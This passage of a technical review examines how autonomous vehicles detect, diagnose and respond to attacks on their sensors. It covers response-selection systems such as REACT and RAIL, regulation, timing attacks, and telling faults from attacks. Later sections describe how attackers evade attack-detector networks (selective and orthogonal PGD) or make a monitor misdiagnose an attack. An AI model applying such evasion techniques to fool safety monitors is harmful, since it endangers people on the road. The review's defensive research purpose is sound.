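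For a camera, a monitor could apply the same idea by storing the position and speed of every car and pedestrian that perception tracks and, if the camera became unreliable, predicting where each would be. These predictions would quickly become inaccurate. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 metres per second squared just after the last trusted frame, a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by 3 metres after one second and by 12 after two. DeLorean's history of 15 seconds or more would be useless for this purpose. The predictions also could not include a pedestrian who appears after the attack begins.

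Another sensor would have to supply what the model can't. This works only if the attacker can't reach every sensor. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) describes that assumption as the basis of research on estimating a system's state under attack. If a camera reports an obstacle and lidar doesn't, one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Radar could settle it if it can detect that kind of obstacle. None of the three can completely replace the others. Lidar and radar, for example, can't read the colour of a traffic light.

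The diagnosis would also have to identify more than the compromised sensor, since the right response to a phantom is to reject one object and keep the rest of the image. A graph like LASE-AD's could support this by linking each sensor to separate properties of each object, such as its distance, speed and type. Rejecting one object would not be enough if an intruder had altered the images inside the computer, so the car would again need to know the class of attack.

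These options all require a vehicle with more than one sensor for perceiving the road. The small research vehicles that steer by a single camera have no other sensor to switch to, so once the camera is identified as compromised, they can do little except stop.

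## Choosing a response when the diagnosis may be wrong

A vehicle needs a rule for turning its monitor's uncertain diagnosis into an action, because the wrong action can do more harm than the attack. For example, if the monitor mistakes a real stop sign for a projected one and the car ignores it, the car may hit someone. Slowing down instead would delay the car by only a few seconds.

### A fixed table of responses

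The simplest kind of rule is a fixed table. Nguyen and colleagues give an untested one that lists countermeasures for each attack signature. The version below splits each of their lists into measures that could run all the time and those that could not.

| Attack | Could always be on | Needs an alarm or a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Altered steering value | Authenticated commands; limits on the size and speed of steering changes; a check that each command is physically plausible | Rejecting the network's commands and switching to a fallback |
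| PGD | A time limit for each frame; a watchdog on computing time; light image filtering | Lower resolution and frame rate |
| Delay or dropped frames | Priority for the control software; rejecting stale frames; limits on network traffic | Restarting stalled software |
| FGSM | Light image filtering; an adversarially trained network | Cautious driving |
| Phantom | Checks on shape, persistence, landmarks and other sensors | None listed |

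Most of the measures are in the middle column, so the vehicle could use them without knowing which attack it faced. Nguyen and colleagues suggest starting by limiting steering commands and rejecting stale frames, neither of which requires a diagnosis. For a phantom, they list further checks but no action to take once those checks confirm that a lane line is false.

A wrong match matters more for the measures in the right-hand column. For example, an overheating processor can slow down frame processing, as an attack can. Restarting the perception software would not cool the processor, and the car could not perceive the road until the software was running again. A fixed table selects the same response whether the monitor's confidence in its match is 55% or 99%.

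### How REACT chooses a response

*REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that calculates a response on the vehicle instead of looking it up. Manufacturers currently rely on security operations centres, where specialists analyse data from the whole fleet. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has warned that responding to a serious attack this way could take days or weeks. Until a response arrives, the car has to keep using a compromised component or do without it.

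REACT starts with an intrusion detector's report of the attack's source, target and outcome. Each of the five possible outcomes has its own list of responses.

| Outcome | Example | Some of the listed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Altered information | An image that makes the network misread a sign | Use redundant data, require extra authentication, restart |
| Altered timing | Delayed messages between components | Correct the timing, redirect traffic, restart |
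| Disclosed information | Eavesdropping on the internal network | Tighten access control, isolate the network, restart |
| Unavailable system | A component flooded with requests | Use redundant data, limit the attacker's resources, enter safe mode |
| Altered behaviour | Tampering with a component's settings | Correct the behaviour, use redundant data, enter safe mode |

Another 14 responses are available for every outcome, including blocking traffic, alerting the manufacturer's security centre and doing nothing.

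REACT then scores the impact of the attack:

$$I = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P + w_E E$$

The terms stand for safety, financial loss, operation, privacy and the environment. Each takes the value 0, 1, 10 or 100, and the weights $w$ set how much each term counts. The first four terms come from HEAVENS, a method for assessing risks while designing a vehicle. Hamad and colleagues added the environment term so that the score could change as the car drives. In their prototype, this term depends only on speed, rising from 0 below 30 kilometres an hour to 100 at 75 or more.

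Each response has a cost and a benefit:

$$c = w_A A + w_{\text{Perf}}\,\text{Perf}, \qquad b = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P$$

$A$ is the loss of availability that the response causes, and $\text{Perf}$ is the loss of performance. The benefit uses the same four categories as the impact, but here they measure how much the response helps. Security experts set the initial values.

Hamad and colleagues compared three ways of choosing from the list. The first picks the response with the greatest benefit, provided that it costs less than the attack's impact:

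$$\max_i\; b_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i < I$$

The second method picks the response with the lowest cost under the same limit. The third ranks responses by a weighted score of cost and benefit, and sometimes chose a response whose cost exceeded the attack's impact. Hamad and colleagues prefer the first method for the immediate response and suggest the second for follow-up steps, such as alerting the manufacturer.

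REACT next checks whether the vehicle can carry out the chosen response, since a car may not have a backup sensor to switch to, for example. If the response is impossible, REACT removes it from the list and chooses again. After applying a response, it waits for a set time and has the detector check whether the attack has stopped. If it hasn't, REACT lowers that response's benefit scores by one step, from 100 to 10 or from 10 to 1, and starts again. If the attack has stopped, REACT varies the weights at random by up to 20% so that an attacker can't easily predict the next response.

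### What the tests of REACT measured

Hamad and colleagues ran REACT on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with a processor comparable to the more powerful chips in cars. The two test scenarios were an adversarial attack on the front camera that affected acceleration at 70 kilometres an hour and a leak of information from a parked car's entertainment system.

The slowest of the three algorithms took 30 milliseconds on average to select a response. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 40 centimetres in that time. The algorithms used between 11 and 19 megabytes of memory. The first two could probably run faster. Hamad and colleagues used a general optimisation solver for them, but REACT can choose only one response at a time, so a single pass through the list of responses would give the same answer.

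These tests measured how REACT chooses responses but not whether those responses help, since no vehicle carried them out. The researchers entered the description of each attack by hand. They also marked every response REACT proposed as impossible, so that it would move on to the next and they could see its order of preference.

For the camera attack, the scenario closest to perception attacks, both the greatest-benefit method and the weighted score selected safe mode. Safe mode is the general fallback that a car could enter after any alarm, so neither method produced a response targeted to the attack.

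Each method chose the same response at every speed, even though the impact score of the camera attack rose from 200 when the car was stationary to 300 at 100 kilometres an hour. Hamad and colleagues attribute the unchanged choices to the high impact scores of both scenarios. The formula also limits the effect of speed, because a higher impact only allows higher-cost responses. The cost of a response doesn't depend on speed, although entering safe mode can be far more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

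REACT's main weakness here is that it treats the detector's report as certain. Hamad and colleagues assume a trusted detector that needs no extra handling of false alarms, and none of their formulas includes the probability that the report is wrong.

### Classifying by outcome or by attack

Hamad and colleagues argue for classifying attacks by their outcome because there are too many attacks to prepare a response for each, and because a response to a specific attack requires precise information from the detector. The detector won't have that information for a new attack, but it may still detect late messages or a component behaving strangely. PercepGuard's design follows similar reasoning, since it compares an object's label with its motion regardless of how the attacker changed the label.

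Classifying problems by outcome works well when every cause of an outcome needs the same response. For example, a car should reject a stale frame whether an intruder delayed it or a cable is loose. This works less well for false information, because a phantom stop sign and a patch that hides a real sign need opposite responses. Restarting the camera software might also remove an intruder's code, but it wouldn't remove a printed patch.

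REACT can partly make up for this by trying another response when the first one fails. That may be enough to deal with an intruder in the entertainment system, but a car approaching a stop sign may not have time for a second attempt.

An attack's outcome can also be ambiguous. Hamad and colleagues use adversarial images as an example of altered information, but in their test they classify the camera attack as altered behaviour because it affected the acceleration. Safe mode is listed as a response to altered behaviour but not to altered information. If the attack had been labelled altered information, REACT could not have chosen safe mode, the response it rated best.

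A vehicle can sensibly base its first reaction on the outcome, particularly when the attack is unfamiliar, and use the attack class to refine its response where causes of the same outcome need opposite treatment. But it should act on the class only when it is sufficiently sure of it.

### How certain the diagnosis has to be

A small calculation shows how sure is sure enough. Let $R$ be the cost of the targeted response when the diagnosis is right, $W$ its cost when the diagnosis is wrong, and $G$ the cost of a cautious general response such as slowing down. If the diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the targeted response has the lower expected cost when

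$$pR + (1-p)W < G, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{W-G}{W-R}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the right targeted response carries a loss of 1, the wrong one a loss of 10, and the general response, slowing down, a loss of 4. The targeted response is then better only when certainty in the diagnosis exceeds $(10-4)/(10-1)$, or two-thirds. At 60% certainty, its expected loss is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.6$, so slowing down is better. At 80% certainty, its expected loss falls to 2.8, so the targeted response is better.

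Waiting for a diagnosis also adds risk, because the attack continues in the meantime. If the delay adds $D$ to the expected harm, the threshold rises to $(W + D - G)/(W - R)$. The threshold falls as the harm from the general response, $G$, increases. This harm depends on the situation, since braking hard in front of a lorry is much more dangerous than easing off on an empty road.

| Situation | Right response | Wrong response | General response | Delay | Certainty needed |
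|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Short wait for the diagnosis | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 78% |
| Long wait for the diagnosis | 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 | Never worth it |
| Braking is dangerous | 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 33% |
| Braking is nearly harmless | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 89% |

As the third row illustrates, waiting for a diagnosis is never worthwhile if the loss from the delay is as large as the most that targeting could save, which is $G - R$. A vehicle can reduce this problem by starting to slow down as soon as the alarm sounds, then switching to a targeted response if the diagnosis becomes clear enough. It then incurs part of the loss from slowing down but doesn't travel at full speed while it waits.

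False alarms change the calculation again, because the car may brake for nothing. Suppose that half of all alarms are false and that slowing down carries a penalty of 4 whether or not there is an attack. If the targeted response carries a penalty of only 1 when there is no attack, as checking an object against a second sensor might, the diagnosis needs to be right in just one-third of real attacks. If that penalty is 10, as it would be for discarding a real stop sign, the targeted response is never worthwhile, even if the monitor identifies every real attack correctly. The harm a response does during a false alarm can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the diagnosis.

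With more than two possible causes, the vehicle can compare the expected cost of every action:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_k P(k)\, C(a,k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability of cause $k$, which may be an attack class, a fault, the weather or a real event on the road. $C(a,k)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when $k$ is the true cause. For a stop sign that may be fake, suppose running a real sign has a loss of 100 and stopping for a fake one has a loss of 5. Driving on is better only if the probability that the sign is fake is more than $100/105$, or about 95%.

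The harm in each of the three cases is hard to measure. DeLorean's tests with one compromised sensor measured the mission delays caused by the targeted response and by ignoring every sensor. They couldn't measure the harm from a wrong diagnosis because DeLorean's diagnosis was right every time.

The probabilities are also hard to estimate. A classifier's test accuracy is a poor estimate of $p$ on a road where faults and bad weather produce symptoms similar to those of an attack. An adaptive attacker could lower $p$ further by choosing the attack that the monitor is most likely to misidentify. If the wrong response helps the attacker, as when a car discards a real sign, the attacker could aim to cause a wrong diagnosis.

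### Blending in a safer command, with a human supervisor

A vehicle can also limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis by acting on it only partly. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, January 2026) describes RAIL, a system that does this by adjusting the driving commands gradually as risk increases. A human supervisor can take over at any time.

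RAIL measures three warning signs, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The curvature cue rises when the path that the car actually follows bends differently from the planned one.
- The collision cue rises as the time left before hitting the nearest threatening object gets shorter.
- The observation cue rises when the lidar readings look unlike those recorded in normal driving.

It combines the three values $r_i$ into a single risk score:

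$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{3}(1 - w_i r_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ are 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for collision and 0.3 for observation. RAIL intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3. With these settings, only the collision cue can push the score over the threshold alone, although Wasif and colleagues say that one strong warning should be enough to raise the score. If the steering is badly wrong on an empty road and the other two cues are zero, the score reaches only 0.3, so RAIL does not intervene. In practice, a slight rise in another cue would trigger a response.

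When RAIL intervenes, it chooses a "shield", a simple safety rule such as limiting the steering, adding some braking or capping the speed. It then blends the shield's command $\tilde{a}$ with the driving network's command $a$:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\tilde{a}$$

The shield's share of the blended command, $\alpha$, grows with the risk. If the network's command is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the shield's is to brake at 3, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the car keeps a constant speed. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, it brakes at 2. A false alarm at low risk therefore disturbs the car's motion only slightly. But blending can be unsafe when one command steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, because the average may steer the car straight into it.

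RAIL learns which shield suits which combination of cues, without identifying the attack. It scores each shield using the three cues, and is more likely to choose a shield with a higher score. A shield earns credit if the supervisor doesn't have to take over soon afterwards, and loses some if it changes the command a lot.

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, against two attacks that each lasted five seconds and recurred every 30 seconds. The first attack put false values on the car's internal network, the Controller Area Network (CAN), to shift the steering or acceleration by up to half of its full range. The second used false lidar readings to make an obstacle appear four metres ahead. The table compares RAIL with PPO, a standard method of training by trial and error, and with HACO and HAIM, two earlier methods that learn from human interventions. All figures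 are percentages.

| Method | CAN: reached goal | CAN: human took over | CAN: attack succeeded | Lidar: reached goal | Lidar: human took over | Lidar: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23 | 85 | 62 | 49 | 21 | 23 |
| HACO | 58 | 90 | 75 | 74 | 24 | 29 |
| HAIM | 62 | 74 | 65 | 77 | 17 | 20 |
| RAIL | 68 | 37 | 34 | 80 | 3 | 11 |

RAIL did best on every measure. Its clearest advantage was under the CAN attack, where the human had to take over about half as often as with HAIM. But a takeover in 37% of attacked drives still demands a lot of a supervisor, especially one responsible for several cars.

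The success columns should be read with some caution. For HACO under the CAN attack, 58% of drives reached the goal without a crash, yet the attack caused a crash or sent the car off the road in 75%. These figures can't both describe the same set of drives. Wasif and colleagues may have counted some results per burst of the attack instead of per drive.

The CAN attack was also easier to contain than a real one might be. It inserted false values after the driving network but before RAIL's safety layer, so RAIL could still correct the command. A post-compromise attacker who altered the command after the safety layer would bypass the shields, although the curvature cue might still reveal the effect. Neither attack involved a camera.

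One experiment compared RAIL's adaptive choice of shield with a fixed one. With the fixed shield, the success rate fell from 85% to 79%, safety violations rose from 0.75 to 1.10 per drive, and average speed fell from 22.8 to 19.7 kilometres an hour. This is some of the best evidence that it is worth choosing a response to suit the symptoms, but the complete system's figures are identical to its results in ordinary driving, so the comparison was apparently made without attacks. Removing the collision cue cut the success rate to 67%, while removing the cue designed to detect lidar spoofing cut it only to 83%. Under those conditions, much of RAIL's benefit came from ordinary collision avoidance.

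### GuardAI's planned recommender

GuardAI, the European project behind the compressed image purifier, plans a system that would choose among many defences. Savva and colleagues describe the system's design mostly in the future tense and report no results. The project runs until September 2027.

The recommender will use a database of attacks and matching defences. Each entry records the type of data involved, the limits on delay and energy, and the conditions of use, such as whether the device is moving or has a network connection. The team plans to simulate attacks, rank the defences under different limits, and train a recommendation model on the results. The model will learn from similarities between cases, as online shops do when they recommend products, and by trial and error. Given the current threat and conditions, it will recommend a defence that balances protection against computing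 time and energy.

Unlike the fixed table and REACT's tests, this design considers whether the available computer can run a defence at that moment. A purifier might be the best choice for a parked drone but too slow for a moving car. However, the published description doesn't cover how the recommender will handle an uncertain diagnosis or an attack missing from the database.

For its drone trials, GuardAI plans to measure the time from detection to mitigation, the share of attacks successfully defended against, and the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. For its road vehicle trials, the listed measures are detection time and the same two error rates. To test the recommender properly, the team would also need to compare it with the best single defence left on all the time, and record what happens when it recommends the wrong defence.

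### What the rules require of vehicles in service

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity requirements for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and the regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The text in force since January 2025 includes several duties to detect and respond:

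- Before approving a vehicle type, the authority must check documents showing that the manufacturer has taken measures to "detect and respond to possible cyber security attacks" and to log data for later analysis.
- The vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and to support the manufacturer's own monitoring.
- The manufacturer must monitor continually, including vehicles already on the road, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs.
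- The manufacturer must mitigate threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define.
- At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring and confirm that its security measures still work.

An annex links specific threats to measures. Vehicles must verify that the messages they receive are authentic and unaltered, and must have measures to detect and recover from denial of service. The wording is weaker for malicious messages on the internal network, which manufacturers "should" consider detecting. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter false sensor data.

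The annex to the UNECE regulation doesn't list printed patches, projected images or adversarial perturbations, although manufacturers must consider any other relevant risk. The regulation also doesn't require a vehicle to identify the type of attack or to choose a response by itself within seconds. A manufacturer could meet much of its duty to respond through a security centre and later software updates.

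The main industry standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), also prescribes no particular technology, and its use is voluntary. Usually known as ISO/SAE 21434, it comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the engineering association SAE International. It covers continual monitoring and vulnerability management until the manufacturer ends cybersecurity support, and it has a separate part on incident response and updates.

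In *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Grimm (2026) compared ISO/SAE 21434 with other security processes and found several gaps, particularly in how to handle an incident. Because an update may take months to develop, Grimm proposes that manufacturers have emergency responses approved along with the vehicle and activate them remotely when needed. One example is cutting the vehicle's internet connection.

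Such responses could contain an attack on a fleet long before an update was ready, but analysts would still have to choose one, which is too slow when a stop sign is 20 metres ahead. An automatic system like REACT or RAIL could act in time. However, both adjust how they choose responses with experience, so a car might eventually respond differently from the one that the authority tested. UNECE requires manufacturers to notify the authority of any modification that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity performance, but it's unclear from the text whether a response rule that changes itself would count. A manufacturer could avoid the question by fixing the costs and thresholds before approval and changing them only through updates, but the rule then couldn't learn from an attack in progress.

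## Telling an attack from a fault, from bad weather and from another attack

A monitor has to rule out causes other than an attack before it can match its response to an attack class. Low sun can wash out a camera image much as a laser does, and a busy network can delay frames much as an intruder does. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that very different disturbances can lead to the same few perception errors: false objects, missed objects and misplaced objects.

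### Faults that look like attacks

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by origin:

- Hardware faults come from damaged or ageing parts, such as a cracked lens, dead pixels or a weakening lidar laser.
- Environmental faults come from outside the sensor. Examples are fog, mud, glare and signals from other vehicles' sensors.
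- Calibration faults occur when a sensor's settings or mounting angle drift, so that it reports objects slightly out of place.
- Software faults arise in the sensor's own embedded software, which may lose data, freeze or attach the wrong time to a frame.
- Combined faults involve several causes at once, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture and then mists up.

Many of these faults have a counterpart among the attacks. The table lists some of these pairs, with evidence that might distinguish the fault from the attack, though this would need testing.

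| Symptom | Natural cause | Similar attack | Evidence that might separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washed-out camera image | Low sun or a reflection | Bright light or laser aimed at the lens | Whether the sun is in that direction |
| Blurred image | Failed image stabiliser | Sound that disturbs the stabiliser | Whether the blur stops when the car moves away |
| Lines across the image | Faulty image sensor | Electromagnetic interference | Whether the lines return after the car leaves the area |
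| False lidar points | Pulses from another car's lidar | Lidar spoofing | Whether the points form a lasting, solid object |
| False radar object | Echoes bouncing off a barrier or wall | Radar spoofing | Whether a nearby surface could produce that echo |
| Missing lidar points | Wet road or dark, absorbent material | Laser that removes an object from the scan | Whether the camera shows such a surface |
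| Late or missing frames | Software delay or lost data | Delay or denial of service | Whether other traffic on the same network is late |

Combined faults are especially hard to recognise. Possenti and colleagues warn that they can look like normal variation in the scene and escape detectors designed for single faults. For example, an unchanging crack produces a different distortion each time the moisture around it changes, so a detector can't rely on a constant pattern.

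Checking timestamps and frame numbers reveals many software faults, comparing sensors reveals calibration drift, and measuring one sensor's condition can reveal dirt or ageing. However, an attack could also set off any of these checks. For example, a late frame fails a timestamp check whether a fault or an attacker delayed it.

### Old data with a fresh timestamp

Fusion software has to combine a camera image and a lidar scan from the same moment, and it uses their timestamps to pair them. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe DejaVu, an attack that spoils this pairing without changing the contents of any image or scan. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network and has three ways to proceed:

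1. Disturb the protocol that keeps the clocks of the vehicle's computers in step.
2. Attach false timestamps to genuine sensor data.
3. Impersonate a sensor and resend its old data with new timestamps.

In each case, the software may combine the current camera image with a lidar scan of a scene that has since changed.

Shahriar and colleagues delayed recorded camera and lidar data and measured the effect on two object detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and one tracker, MMF-JDT. The table gives their results for cars. The detection scores are mean average precision, as in the stop-sign tests. The tracking score starts from 100 and falls when the tracker misses a car, reports one that isn't there or confuses one car with another.

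| Task | No delay | Camera one frame late | Lidar one frame late | Both one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, MVXNet | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Detection, BEVFusion | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| Tracking, MMF-JDT | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

The detectors depended mostly on lidar, while the tracker depended mostly on the camera. A three-frame camera delay cut the tracking score by 73%, to 22.1.

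MVXNet's collapse after a single frame may reflect how detections are scored. The team tested it on KITTI, a set of driving recordings with about ten frames a second. At 30 miles an hour, a parked car ahead comes 1.3 metres closer in the tenth of a second between frames. If the parked car is four metres long, its old and new positions overlap by only about half, and the KITTI benchmark normally requires 70% overlap to count a car as found. The detector may therefore have found many of the cars but put them where they had been a moment earlier, which is still dangerous but different from failing to detect them at all.

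Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. BEVFusion scored the same whether lidar was one frame late or five, although objects move much further in five frames. The tracker still scored 80.9 when both sensors were half a second behind, so its score evidently doesn't penalise an out-of-date view.

The team also ran the attack in a simulator with Autoware, an open-source driving program. The attacker sent old lidar scans just before the genuine ones were due, so that the software was more likely to use the old scans. In one run, the car did not detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

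Ordinary delays can cause errors similar to those from a timing attack. Possenti and colleagues released software that adds artificial faults to sensor recordings, including a timing fault that delays the data by one, two, four or eight frames. The DejaVu tests used attack delays of one to five frames. A monitor that checked only the detected objects would have little chance of telling the fault from the attack.

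Timestamps can partly distinguish ordinary congestion from a DejaVu attack. In congestion, a frame arrives late but carries its true timestamp, so the software can calculate its age. Under DejaVu, the timestamp looks current but the content is old. Shahriar and colleagues suggest comparing sensor data with the vehicle's own motion, which could expose this mismatch. If the wheels have turned far enough for the car to move one metre and the lidar scan hasn't changed, the scan is probably old. But a faulty clock or an error in the timestamping software would produce the same mismatch.

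Impersonating a sensor may leave a better clue. If the real lidar keeps transmitting during the attack, the network carries two scans where there should be one. Congestion delays or loses scans but would rarely add any. The monitor could therefore count messages as well as check their age. An attacker who silenced the real sensor would remove this clue.

Shahriar and colleagues didn't test a physical vehicle or include the random delays of a real network. Their experiments show how much harm the attack can do but can't show how often a monitor would confuse it with congestion.

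### How an error changes on its way to the wheels

By the time an attack affects steering or braking, much of the evidence of its origin may have disappeared. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and drew graphs tracing each attack from the false signal, through the errors that spread from module to module, to a physical result such as a collision.

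Many of the graphs end the same way. A patch can hide an object from a camera, a laser can remove it from a lidar scan, and a radio signal can remove it from radar. In all three cases, the object is missing from the planner's input and the car may hit it. Attacks that create false objects also share a result, usually unnecessary braking.

Errors also change character along the way, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated on recorded driving scenes:

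- **A wrong label became a missing track.** The team changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and discarded the car's track, along with its history. The new track was too short for the software to predict the vehicle's path.
- **A delay became a missing object.** With lidar data one second late, BEVFusion failed to detect a vehicle ten metres ahead.
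- **A position error became a false prediction.** An error of less than one metre in the car's own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

A monitor that examined only the last stage would report a missing prediction in the first case and a dangerous driver in the third, neither of which indicates the real cause.

Tracking and prediction can also remove useful clues. A spoofed object may flicker in the raw detections, but the tracker fills the gaps and produces a steady path. The prediction software may then extend that path so that a false vehicle at medium distance appears about to cut in front of the car. The car brakes hard, and the braking command doesn't include the flicker or where the false vehicle first appeared.

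The software on each vehicle also affects the result. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program, smooths the paths of objects before predicting where they will go, and may not predict the path of a slow object. The same attack could therefore leave different traces on two vehicles with identical sensors but different software.

A monitor could preserve more evidence by recording the output of each stage, then use those records to find the first stage that went wrong. If the raw image and the detections look normal but the label changes between detection and tracking, the cause probably lies between those two stages. Finding the first failure is harder when several modules share an input. Detection, prediction and planning all depend on the car's estimate of its own position, so one false GPS reading can disturb all of them at nearly the same time.

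The team built the graphs by hand from published papers, so the graphs are a guide to what can happen. The team's demonstrations used selected scenes and don't show how often such errors would occur on the road.

### Harmless causes are far more common

Because attacks are rare, a signature that is much more typical of an attack than of a fault can still come from a fault most of the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that harmless disturbances are 1,000 times as common as attacks, and that a certain signature is 50 times as likely to appear during an attack as during a harmless disturbance. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an attack once the monitor has seen the signature $s$:

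$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{attack})}{P(s \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})} = 50 \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{20}$$

Odds of 1 to 20 are a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the car treated every such signature as an attack, it would be wrong about 20 times out of 21.

A second, independent signature of the same strength would raise the odds of an attack to 2.5 to 1, or 71%, and a third would raise the probability to 99%. In the earlier example of expected costs, the car needed about 95% certainty to drive past a stop sign that might be fake. With these base rates, reaching that certainty would require combined evidence that is 20,000 times as likely under attack as without one.

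The calculation works only if the signatures are independent. Low sun brightens the image, lowers the object detector's confidence and makes objects disappear for a few frames. A monitor that counted these effects as three independent signs of an attack would assign a very high probability to an attack when the only cause was low sun.

The base rate also depends on the circumstances. Glare is common when a car drives towards a low sun and unusual in an underground car park, so the same washed-out image is more suspicious in the car park. A monitor could use the time, the map and the weather to adjust its estimate, but an attacker can exploit this by waiting for heavy rain, when the weather is a more likely explanation for poor sensor data.

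No reliable figures exist for how often attacks on cars' perception happen, so engineers would have to guess the base rate. A guess that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the estimated odds of an attack wrong by the same factor. Checking how a response performs over a wide range of base rates is safer than tuning it to one.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

In the attacks described so far, the attacker doesn't try to confuse the monitor. An adaptive attacker can try to avoid detection, make one attack look like another, combine attacks, or falsify the monitor's inputs.

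Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, tested how easily an attacker can avoid detection. They trained a second network beside each image classifier to recognise attacked images. The attacker knew both networks completely and could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255.

An attacker could simply try to fool both networks at every step, but a change that helps against one may undo progress against the other. One of the tailored attacks, selective PGD, therefore works only on whichever network it hasn't yet fooled. It looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

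$$L_f(x+\delta,\, y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y] \;+\; L_g(x+\delta,\, \text{attacked})\,\mathbf{1}[g(x+\delta)=\text{attacked}]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, with loss $L_f$, $g$ is the detector, with loss $L_g$, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term applies only while the classifier is still right, and the second only while the detector still recognises the attack. A related method, orthogonal PGD, takes steps to fool the classifier or evade the detector, and removes from each step the part that would work against the other goal.

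The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN is a collection of photos of house numbers, and the ImageNet test used 50 categories.

| Images | Ordinary PGD | Orthogonal PGD | Orthogonal PGD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet subset | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

A score near zero is worse than guessing because it means the detector rated the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. When Lapid and colleagues set the detectors to allow 5% false alarms, the tailored attacks still succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average.

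Retraining the detectors on images from orthogonal PGD cut the attacks' average success rate to 2% or less. The test images came from the same kind of attack as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would cope with a new attack method. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect, and attacks using them had success rates of up to 17% in some tests.

PROTECTOR argues that fooling two networks at once takes an attacker a lot of effort. In these results, it took very little effort against the original detectors but became difficult after retraining. A second network therefore helps only if its designers have trained it against attackers who expect it.

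Lapid and colleagues tested detectors that give a yes-or-no output. With a monitor that has several labels, an attacker could try to make it output a particular wrong one, much as a tester could steer an image to a chosen specialist in PROTECTOR. This would be easier where attack signatures overlap, as those of FGSM and phantoms did on the small research vehicle.

Imitating another attack is most dangerous when the response to that attack does harm. Suppose a monitor treats a flickering sign as a phantom and ignores it. An attacker could then shine a flickering light on a real stop sign, and the car might drive past it, even though the attacker never tampered with its camera, network or software. If the monitor instead made the car slow down and look again, the attacker would cause only a short delay.

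Attackers can also combine different types of attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a method that uses a printed patch and sound. The patch causes the detector to make a mistake only when the sound blurs the camera image. A monitor might detect the blur but miss the patch. They also cite an attack in which false GPS signals distort lidar scans, because the software uses the car's position to correct each scan for the car's own movement. A diagnosis based on the distorted scan would place the problem in the lidar, although the false signal entered through the GPS. They doubt that this attack is practical, since preparing it would require access to the victim's lidar data.

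### Deciding with false measurements

An attacker who controls some of a monitor's inputs can sometimes make it impossible for the monitor to decide correctly. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, worked out exactly when this happens in a simplified model of a mobile phone network. A learned program distributes traffic among six cells, and a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted fallback when a cell approaches overload. Some measurements come from users' phones, which an attacker may own.

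Suppose the attacker can falsify up to $q$ measurements and the monitor isn't told which. Al-Eryani proved that, without measurement noise, the monitor can keep the network safe without unnecessary interruptions only if it can still determine the safety-relevant state after losing any $2q$ measurements. This condition is also enough to guarantee safety.

The factor of two arises because correct sensors have to outnumber false ones, so three sensors are enough to handle one false sensor and five to handle two. For example, if three sensors measure the gap to the car ahead and at most one is false, readings of 10, 10 and 30 metres mean the gap must be 10. With only two sensors, reporting 10 and 30 metres, either could be false. In Al-Eryani's model, measurements taken over time can also help to fill in missing ones.

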